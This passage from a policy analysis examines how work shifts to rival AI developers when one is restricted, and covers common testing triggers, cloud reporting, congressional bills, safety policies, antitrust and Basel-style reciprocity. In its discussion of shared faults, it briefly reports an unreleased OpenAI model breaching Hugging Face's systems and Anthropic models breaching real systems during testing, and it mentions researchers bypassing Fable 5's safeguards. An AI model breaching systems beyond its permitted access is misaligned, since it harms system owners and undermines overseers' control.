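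Both calculations probably exaggerate how fast Chinese developers would pull ahead, because catching up with a leader is easier than overtaking one. A follower can copy published methods and train on the answers of the leader's models, but neither helps it get past the leader, and Chinese companies would have to make further progress with far less compute. The two sides disagree most about whether a lead of a few months could ever become permanent, for example because the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research. If it could, even a short stop at the wrong moment could give a rival a permanent lead, but otherwise each country loses little by waiting.

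The objection is much weaker for an order against one American developer, because its closest competitors are also American. In June 2026, four American companies had better models than any Chinese company.

Foreign competitors may gain more from orders that cut off foreign customers. A bank in Frankfurt that lost Fable 5 in June could have moved to OpenAI, but OpenAI answers to the same Commerce Department, so the switch would have given the bank little protection against another order. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the June order prompted calls for sovereign AI, meaning models and data centers under a country's own control.

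Few countries can build frontier models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centers with AI chips in only 30 countries, and 2025 figures in which the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 percent. For most governments, sovereign AI would mean running someone else's open-weight model on local machines, and many of the best of these models are Chinese. An American order that frightened enough foreign customers could spread Chinese models abroad while American companies kept their lead at the frontier.

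## What can one government do about rivals that take up the work?

A government that restricts one AI developer can also regulate the companies that might take up that developer's work. The United States has more scope to do this than any other country, because an American developer's closest rivals are mostly American too.

### Testing every comparable model

One remedy is a common trigger, a rule that when someone finds a dangerous ability or a broken safeguard at one developer, every developer with a comparable model has to take the same test. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic alone after Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic then reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws. Under a common trigger, the government would have run Amazon's test on GPT-5.5 within days. If GPT-5.5 had passed, customers who switched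 to it would have had a safer product. If it had failed, the government would have had to restrict both models or explain why it restricted only one.

Developers seem to share faults. In the summer an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An order against OpenAI alone would not have covered Anthropic's models.

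ARI's proposal for federal supervision contains a slower version of this remedy. The regulator would use what its examiners learned at each company to update the minimum standards for all of them, and no update could reduce the public's safety margin. A fault at one company would therefore lead to stricter rules for its rivals, but perhaps only months later. Until then, the rivals could keep selling what the first company had to withdraw.

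A common trigger requires enough testers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published on June 2. The blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate every frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A common trigger would make keeping up harder, because CAISI would receive models from about five developers in the same week.

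Testers also have to know how the safeguard was broken. The more companies and officials who learn the method, the more likely it is to reach someone who will use it.

### India's rule for non-bank lenders

A regulator can also write rules that apply to anyone who carries out a given activity. India moved in this direction with lending. Its prompt corrective action scheme applied only to banks, so a company that a restricted bank turned away could try a non-bank lender. In December 2021 the Reserve Bank of India announced a similar scheme for non-banks that take deposits or are large enough to matter to the whole financial system. The new scheme's controls tighten in steps, keeping a weak lender from taking on more risk and limiting what its controlling shareholders can do, according to Business Standard's *More clarity on shadow banking*.

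The scheme took effect in October 2022. The larger non-banks must generally hold capital equal to 15 percent of their risk-weighted assets. They enter the first tier of restrictions when their capital falls below that level, the second below 12 percent and the third below 9 percent. The Reserve Bank exempted small lenders and, for the first two years, state-owned ones, so these lenders could take on restricted work without facing the same rules.

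There is little evidence on how much leakage the extension has prevented. It may not be much, because Bhamidipati and colleagues found that non-banks had lent little to the risky borrowers whom restricted banks dropped. India also had reason to act because the non-banks themselves could be dangerous. IL&FS, a large infrastructure lender, had defaulted in 2018 and frightened investors away from other non-banks.

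When a rule covers several kinds of lender at once, lending may have nowhere else to move, and the rule can reduce it by more than the regulator intended. This seems to have happened with a later measure. In November 2023 the Reserve Bank required both banks and non-banks to hold more capital against unsecured consumer loans. It also required banks to hold more against many of their loans to non-banks, which depend heavily on bank funding. Bank lending to non-banks slowed sharply, and in 2025 the Reserve Bank reversed that part of the measure.

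An AI version might apply to anyone who sells a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, whatever the company's size. That would include a developer that spends $90 million a year on training, which ARI's rules would leave out. Deciding which models the rule covers is harder than recognizing a loan, because a general-purpose model can do thousands of things and its developer may not know all of them when it goes on sale.

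### Conditions that follow the work

Instead of regulating a whole activity, a government could let rivals take over a restricted developer's customers or chips only if they adopted the same safeguards. Under that rule, a company selling a comparable model to Fable 5's former users would have needed a filter as strict as the one Fable 5 had when it returned.

In the earlier example of 40 million requests, a third moved to a rival with weaker safeguards, and total risk fell by 20. If the rival had to reduce its risk per request from 1.5 to 1 for the requests it took over, total risk would fall by about 27 instead. If it also had to do so for the 60 million requests it was already handling, total risk would fall by about 57. Most of the further reduction would come from the rival's existing requests, which a condition on the displaced work would not cover.

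It would also be hard to tell which work had moved to rivals. A new customer doesn't have to explain why it left its last supplier, and many businesses already pay two developers and would just send more requests to one of them. Chips are easier to track because a lease names the tenant. A regulator could require the chips' owner to write the safeguards into the new lease.

The government can set conditions most easily when it is the customer. According to Khan, OpenAI's blueprint includes a "procurement gate" for federal purchases, although the gate relies on testing methods that nobody has developed yet. So far the Pentagon has done the opposite, replacing Anthropic with suppliers that accepted looser limits on its use of their models.

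Equal safeguards can require substantial extra compute. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20 percent to its compute needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A competitor without such monitoring could do about a fifth more work on the same chips. If it had to match OpenAI, it would lose that advantage and might turn away some of the restricted developer's customers because it lacked the capacity to serve them. That would reduce leakage further, but those customers would have no supplier.

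### Duties on cloud companies and chip suppliers

Governments can also regulate the companies that own the chips. A cloud company may not know what a customer is computing, but it knows how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and how they are connected. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example would take 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A rule could require the cloud company to report a lease of that size, or to refuse it unless the customer had permission to train.

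The United States started building a reporting system of this kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The chip rule of November 2026 goes further for Chinese customers by requiring data centers to get a license to serve them at scale. No equivalent rule applies to an American developer that rents chips from an American company.

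A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may now be too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that the company trained most of the Claude models it released this year with less than that, in many cases far less. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cloud company that reported only runs above the threshold would have reported few of these models' training runs. A regulator could lower the threshold or count all the stages of a model's training together, but either change would require cloud companies to report many more harmless projects. ARI proposes that the regulator review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

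This remedy mainly covers rivals that rent data centers. Google, Meta and SpaceX can train in their own, where no landlord would report them. Nvidia could report its chip sales, but it would not know what buyers did with the chips, and Google designs its own.

When a restricted developer gives up rented chips, a regulator could forbid their owner to rent them to another frontier developer. Leaving the same 50,000 chips without a tenant for 90 days would cost $540 million in lost rent, and the regulator would have to decide who paid. Letting a rival rent the chips but not train on them would cost less, but the rival could easily get around the rule by using them to serve its customers and training on its own chips.

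### What the bills in Congress would allow

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they would require of the other developers.

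| Proposal | Action against one company | Rules for all covered developers | Main opening for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Block a dangerous model | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Rivals may keep weaker safeguards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Refuse to approve a model | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Models already on sale, if approval covers only new releases |
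| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Block a dangerous model | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start only after 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act that Trahan and others introduced in July, which Trahan has since revised, would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defined a catastrophe as one incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would have required a new finding. No other federal official, including the president, could have restricted a frontier model on those grounds. To restrict a rival as well, the Secretary would apparently have needed evidence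 about the rival's own model.

That version would also have put some rivals under closer oversight than others. Only about five of the largest developers would have had to hire independent verifiers, who would have had 72 hours to tell the Secretary about a catastrophic risk. If restricted work had moved to a company outside that group, its incident reports would have gone to a lower official with no duty to pass them on.

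The MONITOR Act would do more to limit displacement, because a rival's next model would have to pass the same check as the restricted developer's. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would let the government limit the pace of the whole industry, which matters when the aim is to gain time. But 18 months is a long wait, because at its usual rate the top score on Epoch AI's index would rise by 21 points in that time, about three times the gap between OpenAI's best model and Meta's in June.

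None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Khan criticizes OpenAI's blueprint because it would replace state laws with a federal system whose tests don't exist yet. Until those tests exist, a rival that took up restricted work might not have to meet either state or federal rules.

### The White House Accord

The White House already has voluntary commitments from several rivals at once. Companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) with President Trump on September 29. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

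Neither deadline deals with leakage directly. If an auditor found a serious fault at one company, that would not trigger tests at the other five, and a signer could still take on work that another had lost. The January standards could help indirectly if they brought the weakest company's controls closer to the strongest's, because displaced work would then do less harm wherever it went. The six companies do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which rent out much of the industry's compute.

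### When developers may relax their own safeguards

Leaked work becomes more dangerous if the companies that receive it lower their standards to compete. Some leading developers' safety policies allow them to do something like this.

Under its Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still linked to the 2025 version.

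Anthropic has made its commitments depend on its rivals in a different way. It used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and the current version of its policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. Its reason for dropping the promise was essentially leakage. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

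The policy now commits Anthropic to delay certain models in two situations. It covers only models that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

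This leaves out the case where Anthropic is level with a rival whose protections are weak. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause then, but does not promise one. The case is realistic, since Anthropic and OpenAI had the same score on Epoch AI's index in November. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company can use its new risk reports to signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to go ahead itself.

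Google used the broadest wording. An earlier version of its Frontier Safety Framework warned that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. The wording may differ in the latest version, 3.1, which Google DeepMind dates to April 17, 2026.

Some companies had promised less to begin with. METR, an organization that tests AI models, surveyed 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine companies had set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had set conditions for halting its development. Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI were among the four with no conditions for halting development.

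Because of clauses like these, restricting one developer could raise risk at more than one of its rivals. Suppose a regulator stops a careful developer, and a careless competitor then releases a comparable model. OpenAI could invoke its clause and loosen its own requirements, although it would still have to be more careful than that competitor.

In practice, OpenAI has held back without waiting for its rivals. In August it paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training meant for deployment and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, after finding that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI was still at or near the top of Epoch AI's index afterward. This is only one case, and the pause was short. Minimum standards such as ARI's would make these clauses matter less, because a developer could not go below the legal minimum whatever its rivals did.

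### Why rivals cannot simply agree to hold back

Developers might avoid this problem by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that legally risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. Arguing that an agreement improves safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

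On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The plaintiffs will probably need more than public statements, because competitors may lawfully ask the government for regulation together or reach the same decision separately. But courts can infer a secret agreement from parallel conduct when other evidence points to one, so the suit may make executives more cautious about discussing a pause.

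The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right, because the law treats different kinds of cooperation differently. Sharing a method of bypassing safeguards, so that other developers can block it, looks like sharing information about cyberattacks, which antitrust officials said in 2014 was unlikely to cause problems. A promise among developers not to train a larger model is much closer to an agreement to limit output.

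Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect companies that used safety talks to fix prices or keep out new competitors. Guidance would be quicker and easier to revise, though it would not stop private customers from suing. The Defense Production Act offers a middle option by giving a legal defense to companies that join voluntary agreements under government supervision. Federal officials used it in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment.

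Developers are also looking for ways to limit themselves separately. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each developer adopt common limits and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss also does not reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

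Developers face less legal risk if they commit to limits separately instead of by agreement, and published figures let each one see whether the others are complying. But these commitments do not bind a company that refuses to make them. A government rule would bind that company too, without requiring competitors to agree with each other.

### Do industry-wide measures punish careful companies?

The usual objection to measures that cover every company is that they burden careful companies because of what careless ones do. The burden may be heaviest for new companies. Khan describes audits and tests before release as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it is about to join the frontier. Exempting small developers would avoid this, but restricted work could then move to them.

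But tests are a much smaller burden than restrictions, so the objection is weaker if the government tests every company and restricts only those that fail. Some customers will still move to the companies that pass, where their work will do less harm.

Careful companies might prefer common tests. A developer that reports a fault and is then the only one to face an order has a reason to look less hard next time. A trigger that applied to every developer would make its competitors check for the same fault. Under ARI's plan, a developer that proved a stronger safeguard could also prompt the regulator to require it of everyone, which would remove some of the cost disadvantage of adopting it first. Anthropic's policy suggests that a credible industry-wide regime would also save developers the cost of protecting their models against theft by one another.

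Rules also have to be clear enough for a careful company to follow. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." A company can't prepare to meet criteria it doesn't know, and its rivals can't learn from its failure to meet them.

The objection that rivals will take up the work is strongest when the government wants to gain time. A developer that passes every test can still advance the frontier while a restricted competitor waits, so the government would have to stop the careful companies too. Based on Epoch AI's scores in June, gaining about seven months would have required stopping the four leading American developers, even if three of them had done nothing wrong.

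## What agreements between governments limit leakage?

A government that restricted all its own leading developers would still have no authority over developers abroad. It would need other governments to act too, and bank regulators have the most experience of arranging this. They use reciprocity, an agreement that one country's regulator will apply another country's restriction to companies in its own territory.

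### How bank regulators apply each other's rules

When lending in a country grows dangerously fast, its regulator can make banks hold extra capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer. The regulator releases the buffer in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Under Basel III the rate runs from 0 to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. A bank that falls short can keep operating but has to limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

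If the buffer applied only to domestic banks, foreign lenders could take their customers, much as foreign branches did in Britain. In a 2011 speech that Aiyar and colleagues quote, Paul Tucker, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that the effect would weaken if lenders elsewhere were "completely free to step into the gap."

Basel III deals with this by tying the buffer to where the borrower is. According to the Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum*, a bank's own rate is the average of the national rates, weighted by where its loans to private borrowers are. Suppose a bank has 60 percent of its loans in a country with a 2 percent buffer and 40 percent in a country with none:

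0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0% = 1.2%

If the bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all of them loans, it needs $1.2 billion of extra capital. Lending another $1 billion in the first country raises that by $20 million, as it would for a local bank, so the foreign bank gains no advantage from being based elsewhere.

The regulator in the borrowers' country sets the buffer rate and tells its foreign counterparts. Each bank's home regulator then makes sure the bank applies that rate to loans to those borrowers, and may demand a higher rate but not a lower one. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) stresses that no power passes between countries, because the home regulator still enforces the rate. It also gives a political reason for the arrangement, which is that a regulator might never use the buffer if it expected foreign banks to gain at its own banks' expense.

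Members of the Basel Committee must reciprocate each other's buffers, but only up to 2.5 percent. If a country set its buffer at 4 percent, its own banks would have to meet the full rate, while a foreign bank's home regulator could require only 2.5 percent. This limit has mattered little so far because no authority has exceeded it, according to *Voluntary reciprocity of macroprudential measures* (Baptista, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). The larger gap is that the buffer applies only to banks, so a foreign investment fund can lend to the same borrowers without one.

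### Europe's voluntary system

The European Union also makes reciprocity mandatory for certain capital rules on property loans. For most other measures, it relies on a voluntary system set up in 2015 by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system.

A country that adopts a measure can ask the ESRB to recommend it to the others. If the ESRB finds that they need to act, it issues a recommendation. The other countries' regulators then normally have three months to apply the same measure or an equivalent one, or they can explain why they won't. They may exempt banks with little business in the country concerned. For example, Germany required an extra 2 percent of capital against home loans, and Belgium applied this to Belgian banks lending in Germany, with a threshold of €10 billion, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Reciprocity*.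 Germany changed the measure in 2025.

By the end of 2025 the ESRB had made recommendations on 28 measures, counting changes to earlier ones and withdrawals. Fourteen countries had asked for them, Belgium most often.

### Has reciprocity reduced leakage?

Governments have mostly complied with the European system. In its first two years, 13 of 28 countries fully complied by adopting the recommended measures, and most of the others gave an adequate reason for not adopting them. Between mid-2021 and mid-2023, the ESRB graded all 30 participating countries fully compliant. In a survey, national authorities called the system effective because countries adopt most of the recommended measures.

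But these results only show that regulators did what they had agreed to do. They don't show that less lending moved. Baptista and colleagues also work for the ESRB's secretariat, and the authorities they surveyed run the system. The authorities complained most often about a lack of data, because they could not easily tell which of their banks held the loans in question. Some also said that nothing happens to a country that ignores a recommendation.

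Research on bank lending gives indirect support for reciprocity. In *Thinking beyond borders*, Cantone and Rancoita (2019) studied lending across European borders and found some evidence in favor of mandatory reciprocity for buffers aimed at a single sector, such as housing. Dennis Reinhardt and Rhiannon Sowerbutts of the Bank of England found in 2015 that borrowing from foreign banks rose after countries tightened capital rules but not after they tightened lending standards, such as limits on mortgage size. Foreign lenders often escape a country's capital rules, while lending standards tend to apply to everyone who lends there. This suggests that leakage falls when a rule covers foreign lenders, as reciprocity is meant to ensure.

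None of this evidence concerns a sanction on a single bank. The Basel buffer applies to all bank lending in a country, and the European measures also cover types of loan or groups of banks. When the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets, no agreement required foreign regulators to do anything about the banks that might take its customers.

### An AI version, step by step

Suppose a regulator finds that a developer's model will write working attacks on software despite its safeguards. Under a reciprocity agreement, the response might go as follows:

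1. The developer's home regulator restricts the model and records the test that it failed.
2. The regulator notifies the other governments and gives them the test and the results in confidence.
3. Each government applies the same limit to the developer's sales, data centers and affiliates in its territory.
4. Each government runs the test on comparable models that companies sell or train in its territory, and restricts those that fail.

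Step 3 would add little to an order that already binds the developer worldwide, as the June order bound Anthropic. It would mainly help with foreign affiliates and partners that the home government cannot reach. Step 4 matters more, because displaced work goes to other companies. Banks don't need an equivalent of step 4, since the buffer applies to every bank that lends in the country.

An AI agreement would also have to cover more territory than the Basel buffer. The buffer protects one country's banking system from a boom in that country's lending, so foreign regulators need to act only on loans made there. But a hacking tool sold in Brazil can be used against a hospital in Ohio, so an AI limit would have to cover sales everywhere.

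Gaps in membership would therefore weaken an agreement. Suppose 30 percent of the restricted work would move abroad, 12 points of it to companies in countries willing to join and 18 points to companies elsewhere. If the willing countries adopt the restriction, the customers behind those 12 points need another supplier, and perhaps half find one outside the agreement. Leakage then falls from 30 percent to 24, rather than to 18. If each unit of work is also twice as dangerous outside the agreement as inside it, the harm from leaked work does not fall at all, because 12 × 1 + 18 × 2 and 24 × 2 both equal 48.

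### What governments would need to share

An agreement would need a common definition of a comparable model, and existing thresholds differ. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's law starts at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would meet only the EU's threshold. The threshold matters less if governments use it only to decide which models to test and then restrict those that fail.

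Governments would also have to exchange confidential findings, which they have done on a small scale. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A wider group of government testing bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, runs joint exercises to make results comparable. But its members have no duty to warn one another when a model fails a test.

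If an order limited training, governments would have to check what foreign data centers were computing. Outsiders can estimate a site's capacity, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, but they cannot tell from its size what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the declared runs.

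The sample could be small. If a fraction f of a developer's chips have worked on an undeclared run and inspectors examine n chips at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of 100,000 chips had been used in a prohibited training run, examining 60 chips chosen at random would expose the run about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors would need to know where all the chips are, but smuggled chips and those at secret sites would not be on their list. Chips would also need tamper-resistant logging, and governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most valuable data centers. No governments have agreed to inspections of this kind.

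### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes an international body that would certify countries instead of companies, based on whether their AI rules and enforcement met a minimum standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialized chips, to those countries.

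Aviation is one of the precedents for this proposal. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other governments' safety oversight, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the agency restored the rating in September 2023. Airlines that had done nothing wrong lost business, which gave them a reason to press their own government to improve its oversight.

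Small markets also have more influence over a developer when they act together. If six countries where a developer earns $100 million each adopted a common rule that cost $500 million to meet, the developer would probably comply, because leaving all six would cost it $600 million.

The rules would be hard to enforce at the border. Customs officers can inspect an aircraft part, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it, and border checks cannot stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model. Excluding a country would also be costly for members. If the uncertified country were China, many would cut themselves off from one of their largest suppliers.

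| System | Who sets the limit | Who enforces it | What happens if a country refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel buffer | The regulator where the borrowers are | Each bank's home regulator | It breaks a commitment to the other members |
| ESRB recommendations | The country that adopts the measure | Other countries' regulators | It has to explain why |
| Reciprocity for AI | The developer's home regulator | Governments wherever the developer or its rivals operate | Work can move there |
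| Certification of countries | An international body | Each country at home, and its trading partners through import bans | It loses markets and perhaps chips |

Certification works slowly, because it raises standards in advance and does not respond to a particular order. A certified country could still let its companies take over the work of a newly restricted developer. Governments could make certification depend on answering other members' emergency notices.

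### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The closest thing to a multinational agreement on frontier models is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on November 9. Six countries and ten companies signed that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), in a list published a day later, names nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

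Several of the declaration's promises would help with reciprocity. The signatories want common methods for evaluating frontier models and faster alerts about serious incidents. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to meet safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities," and the word "recognized" leaves room for one country to accept another's standards. But no clause requires a signatory to apply a restriction that another has placed on a company. The declaration also sets no common limit on risk, so two governments could run the same test and disagree about whether a model had failed. The French and Dutch versions list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but Canada's does not.

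Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Common tests would supply much of what step 4 needs. In the reported remarks, he did not address what other countries should do when one of them restricts a developer. His appeal is not binding, and the summit's call to action concentrated on investment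 in AI for poorer countries.

Talks between the United States and China matter most for leakage, because Chinese companies make the closest foreign substitutes for American models. At a summit in Washington in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could carry the notices in step 2. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on November 19, but it gives no details of the guardrails. Bessent gave a narrower but more specific account, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions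 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would not affect a commercial developer that took up restricted work.

### Would governments enforce an order they thought political?

A government might refuse to enforce a foreign order that it suspected of serving political or trade interests. The allied response to the June directive against Anthropic is some evidence for this.

The directive was a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Until then, allies had been helping to look for vulnerabilities, with 200 institutions in 15 countries using an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

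The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews (2026), *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Politicians of differing views, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, joined the calls for sovereign AI (Shamir (2026), *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). In these responses, the allies wanted to depend less on American companies, not to restrict comparable models of their own.

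The episode is a poor test of reciprocity, though, because Washington was not asking other governments to join in. Its directive treated allied citizens as part of the risk, and once Anthropic had switched the models off worldwide, allies had nothing left to enforce. The directive also singled out one developer, so a European regulator asked to restrict a European company on that basis could fairly have asked why OpenAI was still selling GPT-5.5. Allies would have even less reason to follow an order that came out of a contract dispute, as the Pentagon's ban did. After that ban, British officials tried to attract Anthropic to London.

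Older cases suggest that governments sometimes follow another country's restrictions, but slowly. The United States spent years urging allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G phone networks. Australia did so in 2018. Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in January 2020 and reversed itself that July, while Germany did not settle on a plan to remove Chinese parts from the core of its networks until 2024. Allies moved faster when the restriction covered a type of product rather than one company. After the United States limited exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls within a year. Both presented these as national policy and did not name China as the target, which made it easier to deny that they were following American orders.

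Several features of the Basel rules make a foreign regulator's decision easier to accept. Regulators start from a common measure of credit growth relative to the size of the economy, and they must explain their decisions. The rate applies to domestic and foreign banks alike, so a country cannot use it to favor its own. The 2.5 percent ceiling limits how much any government has to do on another's behalf. For AI, the equivalents might be a test that other governments can repeat, an order covering every domestic model that fails it, and an expiry date. A government could still refuse, but it would have to dispute the test result rather than the other government's motives.

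Speed would remain a problem even among governments that trusted one another. The Basel system gives banks up to 12 months to prepare for a higher buffer, and the ESRB normally gives regulators three months to respond. The June controls lasted 18 days, so on the ESRB's timetable they would have ended more than two months before any other government had to act. An AI agreement would need something like a provisional rule, under which partners restrict a comparable model for a few days while they run the test themselves.

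China's government would be the hardest to persuade. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, so a request that Beijing also restrict a Chinese model would look like another attempt to hold back a competitor. The request would be more credible if Washington had already restricted its own developers under the same test, because American companies would then be giving something up too. Beijing might also have its own reason to agree, since criminals could use a Chinese hacking model against Chinese companies.
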